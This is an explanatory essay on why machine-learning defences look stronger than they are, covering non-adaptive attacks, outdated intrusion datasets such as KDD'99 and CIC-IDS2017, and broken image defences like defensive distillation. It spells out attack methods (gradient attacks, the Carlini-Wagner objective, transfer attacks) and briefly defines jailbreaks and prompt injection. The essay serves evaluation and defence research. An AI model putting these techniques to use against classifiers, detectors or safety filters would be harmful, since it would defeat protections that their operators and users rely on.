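# How outdated datasets and non-adaptive attacks inflate the reported strength of machine-learning defences

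## How a defence is tested and how a test can flatter it

A machine-learning model learns its task from examples, as a spam filter does from mail that people have already sorted. Organisations now use such models to guard networks, screen programs for malicious code and answer questions from the public, so some people profit when the models fail. A defence is a change to a model, its training or its surroundings that is meant to make attacks fail. Researchers usually test a defence by attacking it themselves or by running it on a recorded collection of attacks, then report how often the attacks failed.

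The reported strength of a defence depends on the defence itself and on the attacks and data researchers choose for the test. Defences have looked stronger than they were because researchers used benchmark data that no longer resembled the threat, or attacks that were not adapted to how the defence worked.

### What attackers do

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by when they happen and what the attacker wants. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a model that has already been trained. The altered input, called an adversarial example, stays close to the original but makes the model give the wrong answer. In a photograph, the change can be too small for a person to see. A change to malware hardly needs to be invisible, but the altered program must still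 run and do its harm.

Poisoning attacks come earlier, during training. An attacker who controls part of the training data can degrade the whole model, or change its answers on a few chosen inputs without affecting the rest. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training and sets off later with a trigger in the input. For example, the attacker might paste a small patch onto some training images and relabel them all as one class. The model learns to associate the patch with that class, and then gives that label to any image with the patch.

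Privacy attacks try to extract information from a model rather than change its answers. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. Training lowers the model's error on the examples it uses, so in a simple version of the attack, the attacker guesses that a record was included if the model's error on it is unusually low. Other privacy attacks reconstruct training records or copy the model.

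Language models brought two more kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a prompt that the user, who is the attacker, writes to get the model to break its developer's rules. A prompt injection is a set of instructions that someone hides in content the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from the user's task, and the user is often the victim.

### What the attacker may do and know

No system withstands an attacker who can do anything, so a claim of robustness needs limits. The threat model sets them by stating what the attacker wants, knows and may do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defence itself. Without one, they argue, either no experiment could contradict the claim or a trivial one would. Someone who fools a model with larger input changes than the threat model allows has learned something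 useful about the model, but has not broken the defence, because nobody claimed it would withstand changes that large.

An attacker may want to cause any error at all or one particular error. A malware author, for example, cares only about getting a malicious program accepted as harmless. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal, so it means little unless that goal is stated. Work on images usually also limits what the attacker may do by setting a perturbation budget ε, the largest change to an input that the threat model allows. An altered image x′ is permissible if its distance from the original x is at most ε. One common budget lets the attacker shift every pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 255. Carlini and colleagues concede that such budgets match real threats poorly, but defend them as well-defined and as a minimum test, since a model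 that fails under so narrow a limit will almost certainly fail under a realistic one.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker has full access to its internals, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) further distinguishes black-box attackers who see the model's numerical scores for every possible output from those who see only the final text or label. An attacker who sees the scores can tell whether an attempt came close, which makes the next attempt easier to choose.

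Kerckhoffs's principle, a standard rule in security engineering, is that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about its design except the key. It goes back to the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. For machine learning, this means that a tester should assume the attacker knows which defence is in place and how it works.

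Carlini and colleagues allow a defence to keep a secret from the attacker if the secret is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Random numbers that the defence draws afresh for each input meet both conditions. If the defence instead adds the same random vector to every output, an attacker can extract that vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

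A defence that holds against an attacker with full knowledge also holds against one with less, but success against an attacker who knows little implies nothing about an informed one. Tests should therefore assume an informed attacker, even though real attackers often know very little and Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical kind. Nasr and colleagues extend the principle to computing power. They argue that a defence that falls to a day's work on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors is not secure in the way a cipher is, and that a test which stops short of that effort measures how long the attacker kept trying rather than how strong the defence is.

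A static attack is fixed before the defence is tested, and the tester applies it unchanged. An adaptive attack is one that the tester designs or tunes against the particular defence, knowing how it works. This distinction is separate from how much access the tester has to the model, although Vassilev and colleagues place adaptive attacks under the white-box heading. A tester with full access to a model's internals might still run only an old attack with its default settings, which makes the test white-box but static. Conversely, a person who knows the design of a chatbot's filter can adapt to it through the chat window alone.

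An unchanged attack can do badly against a new defence because people chose its settings by trying it on earlier models. The usual white-box attack on an image classifier follows the gradient, a list of numbers giving how fast the model's error would rise as each pixel value changes. The attacker moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the error, pulls the image back if it has left the budget, and repeats this tens or hundreds of times. The settings include the size of the step, the number of steps and the exact measure of error. A new defence may disrupt this search without removing the inputs that fool the model. In gradient masking, for instance, a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker but leaves all those inputs in place.

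A tester can also miss a defence's weak points by attacking the wrong model. Suppose a defence cleans up each image before the classifier sees it. One common test is to build adversarial examples for the classifier without the cleaning step and then send them to the defended version. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) points out that the defended version can pass this test simply because its weak points differ from those of the undefended classifier.

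### Why robust accuracy can only come out too high

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs still classified correctly after the attacks tried. With several attacks, an input counts as correct only if it survives every one of them. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, count this way: one success by any attack in the set, and the input is lost. For a set of attacks A,

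robust accuracy(A) = (inputs the model gets right and no attack in A breaks) ÷ (all test inputs).

Adding an attack to the test set can only lower the measured robustness or leave it unchanged, because the new attack may break inputs that survived the others, but any input already broken still counts as broken. True robustness under the threat model is the share of inputs that would survive every permitted change. Any real set of attacks tries only some of those changes, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one.

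If a model classifies 1,000 images correctly and attack A breaks 300 of them, a tester who runs only A reports a robust accuracy of 70%. Attack B breaks 500, so a tester who runs only B reports 50%. Since 150 of the images break under both attacks, A and B together break 300 + 500 − 150 = 650. A tester who runs both on the same model therefore reports 35%. A third attack would lower the figure to 30% if it broke another 50 images, but leave it at 35% if it broke only images that A or B had already broken.

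A tester who has run both attacks can still overstate the defence's robustness when combining the results. Averaging them gives 60%. Quoting the stronger attack alone gives 50%, which is still too high because B missed 150 images that A broke. Averaging is worse because adding a useless attack can raise the result. With a third attack that breaks nothing, the mean of 70%, 50% and 100% is about 73%. *RobustBench* (2020), a standard benchmark for the robustness of image classifiers, criticises an earlier benchmark for reporting average instead of worst-case results. Carlini and colleagues also ask for the worst result on each input, though they add that in practice the strongest single attack often comes close to it.

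Uesato and colleagues frame the argument in terms of loss, which measures how wrong a model's answer is. L is the average, over all inputs, of the highest loss that any permissible change could cause. Nobody can compute L exactly for a large model, so testers compute L̂, the average loss at the altered inputs that one attack finds. Each altered input results from a permissible change, so its loss cannot exceed the highest possible, and therefore L̂ ≤ L. Uesato and colleagues call the difference L − L̂ the model's obscurity to that attack, meaning the additional loss that the attack fails to find.

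In ordinary testing, a random sample of everyday photographs gives an estimate of a classifier's error rate that is as likely to be a little high as a little low, and a larger sample makes the estimate more precise. Random sampling is unreliable for finding worst cases. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching even one failure, but an attacker who knows where to look can cause one in a single attempt.

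When an attack finds nothing, either the model is robust or the attack is too weak, as Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) explain in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. They compare a defence to a theorem and its evaluation to the proof. A weak evaluation, like a flawed proof, removes the reason to believe the claim but does not show that it is false. The researchers would assume a defence is not robust until whoever proposes it shows that it is.

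Mathematical proof can instead give a lower bound on robust accuracy. For some models, researchers can certify that no change within the budget alters the answer on a given input, and the share of inputs they certify is the lower bound. If they could certify 200 of the 1,000 images above, the true robust accuracy would be between 20% and 35%. According to *RobustBench*, such lower bounds are often far below the real value, particularly for models that were not trained with certification in mind. The bounds also cover only the inputs that researchers checked.

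For measures where a high number is bad, such as privacy leakage, an attack gives a lower bound on the true value rather than an upper one. If a privacy attack identifies some members of a training set, at least that much leaks, and a better attack may reveal more. Vassilev and colleagues describe how differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn about a single record from a system's output, sets an upper bound on leakage, while practical attacks give a lower bound.

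The one-directional argument assumes that every counted success is real, meaning that the change stayed within the budget and the scoring was right. This is easy to check with images. With language models, a program often has to judge whether a reply was harmful, and an attack may fool that program instead of the model, which is why Nasr and colleagues checked their successes by hand. The argument also applies only to the inputs tested, and a small sample can make a defence look stronger or weaker than it is on other inputs.

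A test can also overstate a defence's strength if its threat model is too narrow. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) points out that the changes inside a fixed budget are only some of the changes that would leave an input's true class intact. It includes a constructed two-class example in which the risk is zero inside the budget but total over all such changes. A better attack would not close that gap, because the missing inputs lie outside the budget it may search.

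### When the data are old

A different problem with recorded data is that they can become outdated. A network-intrusion detector, for example, is scored on a file of recorded traffic in which someone has labelled the attacks. An outdated dataset is a benchmark that no longer represents the attacks, systems or difficulty that a defence now faces.

Suppose a detector catches 99% of the attack types in an old benchmark and 60% of the types that have appeared since. If 40% of the attacks on a live network are new, the detector catches

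0.6 × 99% + 0.4 × 60% = 83.4%.

A test on the old data gives a detection rate of 99%, which is 15.6 percentage points too high. Whoever runs the network cares about the attacks that are missed, and would expect 100 misses in 10,000 attacks but get 1,660.

The error is the share of new attacks times the difference between the two detection rates, here 0.4 × 39 = 15.6 points. It grows as new attacks replace old ones, even if the detector stays the same. This is one form of concept drift, a change over time in the data a detector receives. A benchmark with ten times as much old data would make the 99% estimate more precise but bring it no closer to 83.4%.

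The formula also shows that the error can go in either direction. If the new attacks were easier to catch, the old benchmark would understate the detector's performance. With the same mix and detection rates of 80% on old types and 95% on new ones, the live rate would be 86%, against a benchmark score of 80%. A weak attack can only overstate a defence's strength, so its result is at least an upper bound. A score on old data can't be treated as an upper or lower bound until someone compares that data with current data.

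Old data usually makes a defence look stronger than it is. Developers tune their detectors until they do well on the benchmark, while attackers have every reason to drop the methods that detectors catch. Harmless activity changes too, so a detector trained on normal traffic from years ago may raise false alarms over new software that the benchmark does not contain. Vassilev and colleagues write that a mitigation's worth depends on how it fares against unforeseen attacks as well as existing ones. A dataset of past attacks is a poor guide to how a defence will handle unforeseen ones.

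A single test can have both faults. Nasr and colleagues describe a common practice of testing language-model defences on a fixed set of known jailbreak or injection prompts, which worked on some earlier model when they were published. Such a set is a static attack, because nobody wrote its prompts to target the new defence, and it is also a dataset that goes out of date.

### Repeating a result and trusting it

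A result is repeatable if other people, using the same model, data and attack, get the same number. It is valid if the number measures what the researchers say it measures. In the example of the 1,000 images, the 70% is repeatable because anyone who runs attack A on the same model will find 700 survivors. But it overstates the share that would survive a capable attacker by at least 35 points. The detector's 99% is also repeatable by any laboratory that has the old file.

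Carlini and colleagues urge researchers to release their code and the model they tested, because even careful evaluations can hide fundamental flaws and outsiders can then run their own analyses. The code also specifies the defence completely, which an eight-page paper rarely does. Repeating the original attack with the code confirms the original number, but a better attack may overturn it. When that happens, Carlini and colleagues write that the "original result is wrong" and want later papers to cite the lower figure. If a defence was reported to have 99% accuracy under attack and a later attack reduced that to 80%, later papers would compare against 80%.

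## Network-intrusion datasets that outlived the attacks in them, from 1998

A network-intrusion detector monitors network traffic and raises an alarm when some of it looks like an attack. Until 1998, researchers had no large shared collection of labelled traffic, and most tested their systems on a handful of attacks and little ordinary traffic.

### A simulated air force base

Lincoln Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology produced the first shared collection, with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Lippmann, Fried and colleagues (2000), in *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, write that they did not record a real network because a recording would have exposed private information and live attacks could have damaged working systems. To remove the private information, they would have had to examine every email, file transfer and browsing session.

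They therefore built a private network that imitated a small Air Force base and its link to the internet. Programs simulated hundreds of secretaries, programmers and managers sending mail, browsing the web and logging in to other machines. Software made a few real computers look like thousands. The team generated some emails from the word statistics of about 10,000 real messages and took others from public mailing lists.

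The team launched more than 300 attacks of 32 types into this traffic (the paper's abstract counts 38 types). The attacks fell into four categories. Denial-of-service attacks overload or crash a machine, remote-to-local attacks give an outsider the access of a local user, user-to-root attacks give a local user full control, and probes scan a network for weak points.

In the DARPA 1998 evaluation, six research groups tuned their detectors on seven weeks of labelled traffic and then ran them on two further weeks without labels. At ten false alarms a day, the best systems found 63% to 93% of the attacks whose types were in the training data. They missed roughly half of the new denial-of-service and remote-to-local attacks, which appeared only in the test weeks. This was an early sign that detectors could do badly on attacks newer than their training data.

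Many later researchers worked only from a table that Stolfo and colleagues made from the raw traffic. It is known as KDD'99, after the 1999 KDD Cup, a data-mining contest. *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* (Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues, 2009) describes each row as a single connection with a label and 41 ready-made features. Some features describe the connection itself. Others count recent connections to the same host or service, either in the past two seconds or, to catch slow scans, among the past 100 connections. A third group comes from the connection's content, such as the number of failed logins.

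KDD'99 turned intrusion detection into an ordinary classification exercise, because anyone with a standard machine-learning package could download the table and get a score without capturing any network traffic. *A Review of KDD99 Dataset Usage in Intrusion Detection and Machine Learning* (Özgür and Erdem, 2016) calls it the field's de facto dataset. NSL-KDD, a selection from KDD'99 that Tavallaee and colleagues published in 2009, is even easier to use because it is smaller, with 125,973 training records and 22,544 test records, compared with almost 4.9 million and 311,000 in KDD'99. *IntrusionX* (2025), which proposes a neural-network detector, still recommends NSL-KDD for its compact size and accessibility, and describes newer datasets as large and hard to prepare.

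### What the critics found

John McHugh of Carnegie Mellon University published the first detailed critique, *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000). He objected that nobody had shown that the simulated background traffic would trigger false alarms at the same rate as real traffic. Real networks carry a lot of harmless junk, such as malformed packets and sudden floods from badly written software, and he found no sign that the simulation included it.

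The simulated base also carried very little traffic. McHugh sampled four days and found average rates between 9 and 51 kilobits per second, while an engineering school with about 1,000 machines carried about 10 megabits per second. If the mix of traffic stays the same, false alarms should rise in proportion to its volume. A detector that raised ten a day at 50 kilobits per second would then raise about 2,000 a day at the engineering school. Lippmann and colleagues themselves consider a detector almost unusable once its false alarms number in the hundreds.

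The attacks were also oddly distributed. The data held 114 user-to-root attacks and only 64 probes, although probes were by far the most common kind in practice. Only a few of the simulated machines faced anything worse than a probe, so a participant could have cut false alarms by ignoring the other machines. McHugh argued that the experimenters had the burden of showing that the artificial setting had not shaped the results. He did not claim that the results were wrong or accuse any participant of ignoring machines.

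Mahoney and Chan then found traces of the simulation in DARPA's data, which Tavallaee and colleagues summarise. Every packet has a time-to-live value, a counter that each router lowers by one. The values 126 and 253 occurred only in hostile traffic, while most background traffic had 127 or 254. A detector that learned to raise an alarm at 126 and 253 would catch every attack with those values and raise no false alarms, but the rule has nothing to do with attacking and would be worthless on another network.

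These artefacts did not affect KDD'99, because none of its 41 features depends on them. But it also contained repeated records, and Tavallaee and colleagues measured the extent of this problem by deleting all the duplicates.

| KDD'99 records | As published | Distinct | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, attacks | 3,925,650 | 262,178 | 93.32% |
| Training, normal | 972,781 | 812,814 | 16.44% |
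| Test, attacks | 250,436 | 29,378 | 88.26% |
| Test, normal | 60,591 | 47,911 | 20.92% |

Duplicates made up 78.05% of the training records and 75.15% of the test records. Two denial-of-service attacks, smurf and neptune, generate huge volumes of traffic and make up over 71% of the test file.

Duplicate records in a test file raise a detector's score by giving it credit for the same decision thousands of times. On the published KDD'99 test file, a program that labels every connection an attack is right 80.5% of the time, but only 38% of the time once duplicates are removed.

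Duplicate records also let test answers leak into training. Many researchers drew both training and test samples from the KDD'99 training file, so copies of the same record could appear in both, and a classifier could label the test copy correctly by memorising the training copy. These samples also left out the 14 attack types that occur only in the official test file, so the studies didn't test classifiers on new attacks, which DARPA's evaluation had included.

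To see how easy the data were, Tavallaee and colleagues trained each of seven standard learning methods, at default settings, on three random samples of 50,000 records. All 21 resulting classifiers were right on the same 97.97% of records in the training file and 86.64% in the test file. Counting each distinct record once lowers those shares only to 93.80% and 83.41%, so by this measure most of the distinct records were easy too.

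NSL-KDD is harder than KDD'99 mainly because Tavallaee and colleagues, besides removing duplicates, sampled more heavily from records that some of their 21 classifiers got wrong. Records that all 21 classified correctly make up 83% of the distinct KDD'99 test records but only 47% of the NSL-KDD test file. A detector's lower score on NSL-KDD therefore reflects both changes. The score doesn't measure how well the detector handles newer attacks, because every record still comes from 1998 traffic.

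Duplicates can also push a score down. A support vector machine scored 65.01% on the original test file because it got one of the most frequent records wrong. It was the only method that did better on NSL-KDD, where that record occurs once.

In 2010 Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why operators hardly used machine-learning detectors that did so well in papers. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025) recounts that Sommer and Paxson pointed to the serious consequences of errors, the enormous variety of traffic, the difficulty of explaining an alarm and the lack of sound ways to evaluate a detector. A laboratory test hides many of these problems, because the same simulated network supplies the training and test traffic and the experimenter decides how common attacks are.

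The proportion of attacks in a dataset can alone change how good a detector looks. Goldschmidt and Chudá give the example of a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless traffic. With one attack for every 100 harmless events, it produces 100 false alarms for every 99 real ones, so more than half of the alarms an analyst checks are false. In the KDD'99 test file, attacks outnumber normal records by about four to one, so with the same two rates only about one alarm in 400 would be false.

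### How long the old data stayed in use

Researchers kept using the data despite these criticisms. *A Review of the Duality of Adversarial Learning in Network Intrusion* (Saini, Chennamaneni and Sawyerr, 2024) cites Alshamy and colleagues, who examined 39 studies from 2017 to 2020 that used machine learning to classify intrusions. Of these studies, 66% used KDD'99 or NSL-KDD, and 46% used KDD'99 itself, at least eight years after Tavallaee and colleagues had counted its duplicates. The paper also cites two smaller reviews, in which eight of ten studies and all six studies, respectively, used at least one of the two datasets.

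Goldschmidt and Chudá got a very different result when they reviewed 45 papers from leading security conferences between 2020 and 2023. NSL-KDD appeared three times and KDD'99 once. The most popular public dataset, CIC-IDS2017, appeared in 29% of the papers, and most teams had collected their own data. Goldschmidt and Chudá attribute the difference partly to the more recent period they covered and partly to stricter reviewing at these conferences.

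Both counts can be right, because they cover different kinds of literature. Reviews that are not limited to top conferences still find the old data, though not everywhere. *Temporal Analysis Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025) lists NSL-KDD among the three most used datasets, along with CIC-IDS2017 and UNSW-NB15, a 2015 collection, although more than 80 are available. CIC-IDS2017 appears eleven times and NSL-KDD once in *Few-Shot Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), a review of detectors that learn from very few examples.

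*An Evaluation Framework for Network IDS/IPS Datasets* (2025) scores datasets on how well they match the technology that several industries use. NSL-KDD scores 0.015 to 0.020, compared with 0.062 to 0.077 for the best dataset, because its traffic is outdated and covers few protocols. The framework also rates CIC-IDS2017, the usual replacement for older datasets, poorly for the relevance of its attacks in every industry it considers.

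### Errors in the replacement

CIC-IDS2017 contains five days of traffic with 14 types of attack. It was published both as raw packets and as a ready-made table with one flow per row. A flow is a run of packets that share the same two addresses, two ports and protocol. The program CICFlowMeter assembled the flows and calculated their features.

Every feature depends on where the program starts and ends a flow. If it closes a connection too early, the last few packets become a second flow with a meaningless duration and size. Labelling can also go wrong, because dataset makers usually mark all traffic between certain addresses at certain times as an attack. A mistake in the times or addresses mislabels all the traffic it affects.

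*Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, 2021) examined CIC-IDS2017 by hand and found faults in its traffic generation, flow construction, feature calculation and labelling. The researchers rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the traffic traces. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) found undocumented errors at many stages of both CIC-IDS2017 and its 2018 successor, including in how the makers staged the attacks. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* (Lanvin and colleagues) reported further flaws in the labelling and faults in the packet capture itself. According to Goldschmidt and Chudá, Flood and colleagues have since shown mislabelling in several other popular datasets.

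Several groups published corrected versions, and detection scores on them went up. Engelen and colleagues report significant improvements, as does *Network Intrusion Detection*, which introduced a new flow-extraction program and found that every algorithm tested did better on the program's output. On balance, then, the errors had made detectors look weaker than they were on this traffic.

If an attack is labelled "benign", a detector that recognises it is scored as raising a false alarm, and a detector trained on such labels learns contradictions. Individual errors can still raise a detector's score, for instance when it misses an attack that nobody labelled as one.

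The corrections solved only part of the problem. Most of the conference papers in Goldschmidt and Chudá's count that used CIC-IDS2017 used the original version, with its known errors. *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024) points out that even the repaired CICFlowMeter differs from the flow meters in real networks, which close a long-running flow after a set period and begin a new record. CICFlowMeter has no such standard limit, so a detector trained on its output may receive records split at different points once deployed.

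Duplicates also remain a problem. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) had to remove exact copies and flows with conflicting labels from a corrected release before running adversarial tests on it. In *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026), Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues used CIC-IDS2017 and two other datasets to study when a retrained detector should replace the one in service. They had kept training and test rows separate, but an audit found rows with identical features in both sets. When they repeated the central experiments with each group of identical rows confined to one set, the main result held, but some conclusions about particular updating methods became narrower.

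### The case for a fixed benchmark

Old datasets are useful for comparison, because nobody can fairly rank detectors tested on different traffic. Goldschmidt and Chudá accept that regular updates would keep a dataset representative, but note that fair comparison needs data that stay the same. McHugh granted that DARPA's dataset was the only substantial one available at the time for repeatable comparisons. Tavallaee and colleagues offered NSL-KDD to help researchers compare methods, while acknowledging that it might not represent real networks well.

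Good alternatives are also hard to produce. Real traffic contains confidential material, and removing it also removes content that some detectors need. Even experts struggle to label the rest. Only 17% of the 89 public datasets that Goldschmidt and Chudá examined take all their normal activity from real traffic. Anyone can repeat a test on KDD'99, but researchers who collect their own data seldom publish them, so outsiders can't check the results.

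But a shared dataset only supports comparison if people use it in the same way. *Exploring discrepancies in findings obtained with the KDD Cup '99 data set* (Engen, Vincent and Phalp) reports that published findings on KDD'99 disagree. Papers also differ over what CIC-IDS2017 contains. A ranking of methods may also not hold on other traffic. McHugh quotes Stephen Moshier, an early researcher in spotting words in recorded speech, who found that the results of his comparisons changed with the test collection and became stable only when the collection was much larger. A single repeated record can be enough to reorder the methods, as with the support vector machine whose score fell to 65% because of one.

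A shortage of newer datasets has also become a weaker reason to use old ones. Of the 89 public datasets, 51 date from 2020 or later, and Goldschmidt and Chudá suspect that researchers now lack knowledge about the data rather than data itself. However, moving to newer datasets can leave a study with no other results to compare against, since many of the datasets in the few-shot review were used in only one study.

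Size also still affects which datasets researchers use. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tests on UNSW-NB15, the original and a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, and the original version of its 2018 successor. It leaves out the corrected 2018 data, about 63 million records, because of limited computing power and storage.

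## Early image defences and misleading gradients, 2014 to 2018

Ageing data is less of a problem for image classification than for intrusion detection, because an old photograph of a truck is still a valid test image. Between 2014 and 2018, tests of image defences went wrong mainly because of the attacks. Researchers tested new defences against attacks that were too weak, or against strong attacks that stalled because of some feature of the defence, and took the attacks' failure as a sign of robustness.

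Most of these tests used one of three image collections. MNIST has 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small colour images of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and birds. ImageNet, the hardest of the three, has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

### How a gradient attack finds an adversarial image

A neural network turns pixel values into a score for each class through a chain of arithmetic. Training software works back along the chain to calculate how the loss, or error, would change if each weight changed slightly, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker can run the same calculation for the pixels and adjust the image to raise the loss, leaving the weights unchanged.

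Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and L the loss. The attacker uses only the signs of the gradient ∇ₓL, so every pixel moves up or down by the full perturbation budget ε. With ε set to a quarter of the pixel range, this single step made a network misclassify 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits.

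Goodfellow and colleagues explain why tiny changes to an image have such a large effect by considering a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If the attack changes each of n pixels by ε and the average weight has size m, the output shifts by εmn. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even when the change to each one is small. For the same ε and m, the shift is 342 times larger for an ImageNet picture with 268,203 values than for an MNIST digit with 784.

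One step is the best possible attack on a linear model. The loss of a deep network is curved, however, so its slope at the original image can be a poor guide to its value at the edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual white-box attack, therefore recalculates the gradient after each small step:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))),

where α is the size of one step and Π, the projection, moves any pixel that has left the budget back to its edge. If a pixel starts at 100 and the budget is 8, it may range from 92 to 108. From 107, a step of 2 would take it to 109, and the projection returns it to 108. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start the search at a random point within the budget and can repeat it from other starting points, in case one run gets stuck.

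An attacker can also work without the target's gradient. Adversarial images made for one network often fool another, so the attacker can make them on their own network and send them to the target. Researchers call this a transferred attack.

### Why weak attacks made defences look strong

Mądry and colleagues ran several of these attacks on a single CIFAR-10 network with the same budget, 8 on the 255-point pixel scale.

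| Attack on the same network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD images transferred from an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |
| PGD images transferred from a second network trained in the same way | 64.2% |
| One step, using the network's own gradient | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

A tester who used only images from the ordinary copy would have reported that the attack had almost no effect. The one-step test overstates the network's robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

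The overstatement can be much larger when a defence was trained against the weak attack. Goodfellow and colleagues had also proposed adversarial training, which adds adversarial images with their correct labels to the training data. When they trained a network on one-step images, its error rate on such images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained this way had no robustness to PGD for large budgets. The one-step method produces such a restricted set of images that a network can overfit to them.

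Some published figures could not have been right. Mądry and colleagues cite a paper that reported 70% accuracy against an attacker who could change each pixel by up to 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of 0.5 is enough to turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could identify. The paper had tested only the one-step attack.

### Defensive distillation

The best-known early defence was defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. It changes the last stage of a classifier, the softmax, which converts the class scores Z into probabilities:

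probability of class i = exp(Zᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ/T).

The temperature, T, is normally 1. A high temperature evens out the probabilities. The developer trains one network at a high temperature, then trains a second network of the same size, at the same temperature, to reproduce the first one's probabilities. The developer then sets the second network's temperature back to 1 for use. Learning from graded probabilities instead of hard labels was meant to make the network less sensitive to small changes in the image.

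Papernot and colleagues tested defensive distillation against an existing attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. At a temperature of 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. They also found that distillation shrank the gradients by factors of up to 10³⁰, which they took as evidence of a smoother and therefore more robust model. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

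In the same month, Carlini and Wagner's *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) showed that a slightly modified standard attack broke the defence on MNIST. The attack made the network give a chosen wrong answer on 96.4% of images by changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), explains why the earlier attacks had failed. A network trained at temperature T = 100 learns to produce scores about 100 times larger to make up for the division by T. When the developer sets T back to 1, the scores are no longer scaled down. The absolute values of the scores for one image added up to an average of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

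Such large scores make the gradient vanish. If the top class scores 5 more than its only rival, the rival's probability is about 0.7%. If it scores 500 more, the probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷, but the smallest positive number in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵. The computer therefore rounds both the probability and the gradient to zero. Adversarial images still existed despite the tiny gradients, which came from the scale of the scores.

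Carlini and Wagner show that dividing the scores by T again is enough to make one of the older attacks work. The fast gradient sign method still fails, and they write that they cannot explain why.

Their own attack uses the scores directly and skips the softmax. For a target class t, it searches for a change δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ).

The first term keeps the change small. The second is positive as long as some other class scores higher than t, so lowering it pushes the image towards the wrong answer. The constant c sets the balance between the two, and κ sets how far the target class's score should exceed the others. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for f. The best needed changes about a third as large as the worst, which was the one earlier papers had recommended most often.

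This attack succeeded on every image they tried against the distilled networks. Distillation raised the average change required, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. They call this benefit marginal. In the original tests, raising the temperature had steadily reduced attack success. With the new attack, temperature and the size of the change were almost uncorrelated (−0.05).

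They also broke the defence without using its gradients. Images that an undefended network misclassified with high confidence transferred to the distilled network, and when κ was set to 40, practically all of them did.

### Ten detectors and what MNIST did not predict

Nobody had managed to classify adversarial images correctly, so some researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) re-tested ten such detectors from seven papers. It considered an attacker who does not know that a detector exists, one who knows its design but not its trained weights, and one who knows everything about it.

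Six of the ten detectors did much worse than reported, even against an attacker who knew nothing about them. One detector, which monitored the classifier's inner layers, had caught 99% of images from simple attacks. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of unaltered images.

Even a strong attack could miss some detectors' weaknesses if it ignored the defence. Grosse and colleagues added an "adversarial" class to a classifier, which then caught 98.5% of Carlini-Wagner images on MNIST when the attacker ignored the defence. When Carlini and Wagner ran the same algorithm on the defended network, it succeeded every time, with changes to the images only 10% larger. An attacker who trained a copy of the defence on separate data succeeded 98% of the time.

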